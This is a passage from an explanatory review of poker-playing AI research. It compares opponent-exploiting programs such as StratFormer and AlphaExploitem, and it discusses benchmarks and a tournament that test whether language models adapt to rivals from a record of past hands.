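The average gain is 0.106, but almost two thirds of the total comes from the strong maniac. Without that opponent, the average is about 0.04. StratFormer gained 65% of what a best response could have won against the strong maniac, but only about 11% against the other eleven opponents.

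StratFormer did worst against the rival that called a little too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much, which is a mistake against someone who rarely folds. Against the equilibrium player, it did 0.05 worse than another equilibrium player would have.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck. The margins of error come from only three trials per rival, and correcting for so few would roughly double them. Five of the gains, and the loss to the mild over-caller, would still be clearly different from zero.

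The researchers also tested versions of StratFormer with parts of the training changed. One version, which had no separate prediction stage and learned only from best responses, gained almost as much on average (0.102) but lost 0.101 to equilibrium play. Another, which put less weight on predicting the rival during the last stage of training, gained 0.061 and lost 0.283 to equilibrium play. These results suggest that learning to predict the rival makes StratFormer steadier, though each version played only one trial of 1,500 hands per rival. They do not show that StratFormer uses its predictions during a match. Caen and colleagues did not test the trained player with the record of past hands hidden, so some of the gain could come from a fixed style that happens to beat reckless players.

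### What the two programs need in training

StratFormer needs an exact equilibrium strategy, the best response to each training rival and a measure of how exploitable that rival is. A computer can calculate all three in Leduc but not in Texas hold'em, where Caen and colleagues expect to need approximations. AlphaExploitem looks easier to extend because it needs only a simulator of the game and flawed rivals to train against. But someone has to write the scripted players, and Murgoci and colleagues warn that this may be harder in a larger game, where a player can go wrong in many more ways.

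AlphaExploitem closed 45% of the gap in winnings between equilibrium play and a best response against its held-out rivals, and StratFormer closed 23%. This is a fairer comparison than winnings alone, since an equilibrium player already won 0.53 from AlphaExploitem's held-out rivals and almost nothing from StratFormer's. AlphaExploitem probably had the easier task, because a player who raises three times in four is easier to recognise than one whose frequencies are slightly off.

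Neither program has been shown to work against human players, because the test opponents followed fixed scripts. Only one opponent changed its play, switching between the maniac and folder strategies every 50 hands of Kuhn poker.

### Language models with no record to read

A language model can read past hands as text in its prompt, so it needs no special network for them. It might also know something about poker habits from the books and forum discussions in its training data. However, two of the most detailed tests of language models in poker leave out past hands.

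In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands, and they used AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. The prompt described only the current hand. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 0.16 big blinds per hand, GPT-5.4 lost 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.20. A script that folded whenever it could lost 0.65, and GPT-4 lost 1.36.

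These results show large progress in basic play, but they cannot show adaptation, because the models had no memory of earlier hands and their opponent, GTO Wizard AI, had almost no habits to exploit. GTO Wizard AI did not adapt either, so the models were not punished for being predictable. Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing an action that loses money even against equilibrium play, which their benchmark penalises, and choosing a sound action too often or too rarely, which it does not.

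The models probably make many mistakes of the second kind. GPT-5.3 reraised an opening raise only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. A rival who noticed this could fold to its reraises and lose very little. The models also made simpler errors. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reduced these losses by combining a language model with handwritten rules. Before each decision, a program classifies the cards, the betting so far and the strength of the model's hand, then selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The advice includes a betting budget for each type of hand. For instance, a pair that uses the highest shared card can typically support bets in two rounds. Once earlier bets have used up the budget, the program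 stops offering the option to bet. The language model chooses among the remaining actions.

| Winnings in big blinds per hand against GTO Wizard AI | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.132 | −0.057 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.204 | −0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.170 | −0.087 |
| Rules alone, with no language model | not applicable | −0.132 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and combining them cut losses by more than half. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain, because its result with PokerSkill has a margin of 0.064. The paper calls these margins one standard error in one place and 95% intervals in another. If they are standard errors, the improvement for Opus 4.7 could be luck, while the one for GPT-5.5 probably is not.

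Li and colleagues describe this as expert-level play without training or solvers, the programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies. They base "expert-level" on an indirect comparison with Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018 and had lost 0.194 to GTO Wizard AI in an earlier match. PokerSkill does not consult a solver during play, but Li and colleagues wrote its rules using what they had learned from studying solvers' strategies.

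PokerSkill keeps its conversation with the model only until the end of the hand, so it has no record of how the rival played earlier hands. In one recorded hand, GPT-5.5 held a worthless five and four after the last shared card, and the rules allowed it to bluff, make a small bet or check. It bet 21 big blinds into a pot of 28, giving as one reason that the rival's check in the previous round made many strong hands unlikely. That is a reasonable inference about players in general, but, like Loki's generic model, it would be the same for a rival who often checks with strong hands to set a trap. The improvement from PokerSkill therefore comes entirely from playing better against any rival.

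### A tournament with every card on the record

Google's poker benchmark gives the models a record of past hands. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Google, 2026) presented it as a test of inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their playing styles. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the full tournament, in which ten language models played two-player no-limit hold'em. Each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every series of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time.

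The models played in episodes of 100 hands, and each saw a complete text history of the earlier hands in the episode, including both players' private cards, even after a fold. This removes the problem of hidden folded cards that earlier opponent models faced. The models were prompted to play close to equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit the other player's tendencies.

GPT-5.2 won the most, 0.47 big blinds per hand, and was the only model to win a majority of its matches against every other model. OpenAI's o3 won 0.30 and Grok 4 won 0.27. GPT-5 mini lost 0.95, more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

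The models had very different styles. Gemini 3 Pro voluntarily put money into the pot in 55% of hands, and GPT-5.2 did so in 96%. When the other player opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and reraised 6%, while Grok 4 folded 13% and reraised 57%.

A hundred hands are enough to show such differences. Each player opens the betting in 50 of them. If a model raised in all 50, Gemini 3 Pro would fold about 22 times and GPT-5.2 about 4 times. A model that adapted should then raise with more hands against Gemini 3 Pro. The published frequencies are averages over all nine opponents, so they don't show whether any model did.

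Beating weak players is not evidence of adaptation either. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but finished ahead in only three of its nine pairings, so much of its profit came from a few large wins. The next table compares three models' tournament results with their results against GTO Wizard AI.

| Winnings in big blinds per hand | Against GTO Wizard AI | Against the other language models |
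|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | −0.60 | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.22 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.30 | −0.15 |

Grok 4 did worst of the three against GTO Wizard AI and best against the other models. It might have learned the other models' weaknesses from the record, which Provost and colleagues did not provide in their test against GTO Wizard AI. But a fixed, very aggressive style could produce the same pattern, since constant raising wins a lot from players who respond badly and loses a lot to one who responds well. The tests also used different prompts, and players started each hand with twice as many chips against GTO Wizard AI.

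### Testing whether a language model uses the record

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the full record of play, so other researchers could check whether a model's play changes between the first and last hands of an episode. A change that suited the rival would suggest that the model was adapting to that rival. Stronger evidence would come from repeating the matches without the record of past hands, as Murgoci and colleagues did, or with a different player's record in its place.

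Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, make this kind of comparison for language models in six kinds of task, including a poker task in which the rivals' strategies are there to be discovered. They run the same model with and without its earlier experience and calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A model that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The highest gain across all six tasks was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, the gain fell to 18.2%. Other systems designed to manage memory did not beat the plain history either.

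So language models can learn from a record of earlier attempts, but they miss most of the possible improvement. These averages include tasks such as querying databases and forecasting sales, where luck matters less than in poker. Asawa and colleagues also found that models relied too much on their most recent experience, which in poker could mean changing strategy after a single surprising showdown.

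*Poker Arena* (2026) applies the idea to no-limit hold'em with up to seven players. Each model writes notes on its opponents during a session and can carry a memory into later sessions. The researchers can replace that memory with an empty one or with a file from elsewhere, which allows both kinds of test. But a session lasts only twenty hands, which gives a model very little evidence about any one opponent.

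Longer tests would be affordable. In Provost and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.3's result over 5,000 hands had a standard error of about 0.03 big blinds per hand. If a test against weaker rivals were equally precise, two 5,000-hand runs, one with the record of past hands and one without, would measure the difference to within about 0.08. By comparison, AlphaExploitem's winnings in Leduc fell by more than 0.5 when its record was removed. Each run would cost roughly $1,000 at the price Provost and colleagues paid, plus the cost of processing the longer prompts.
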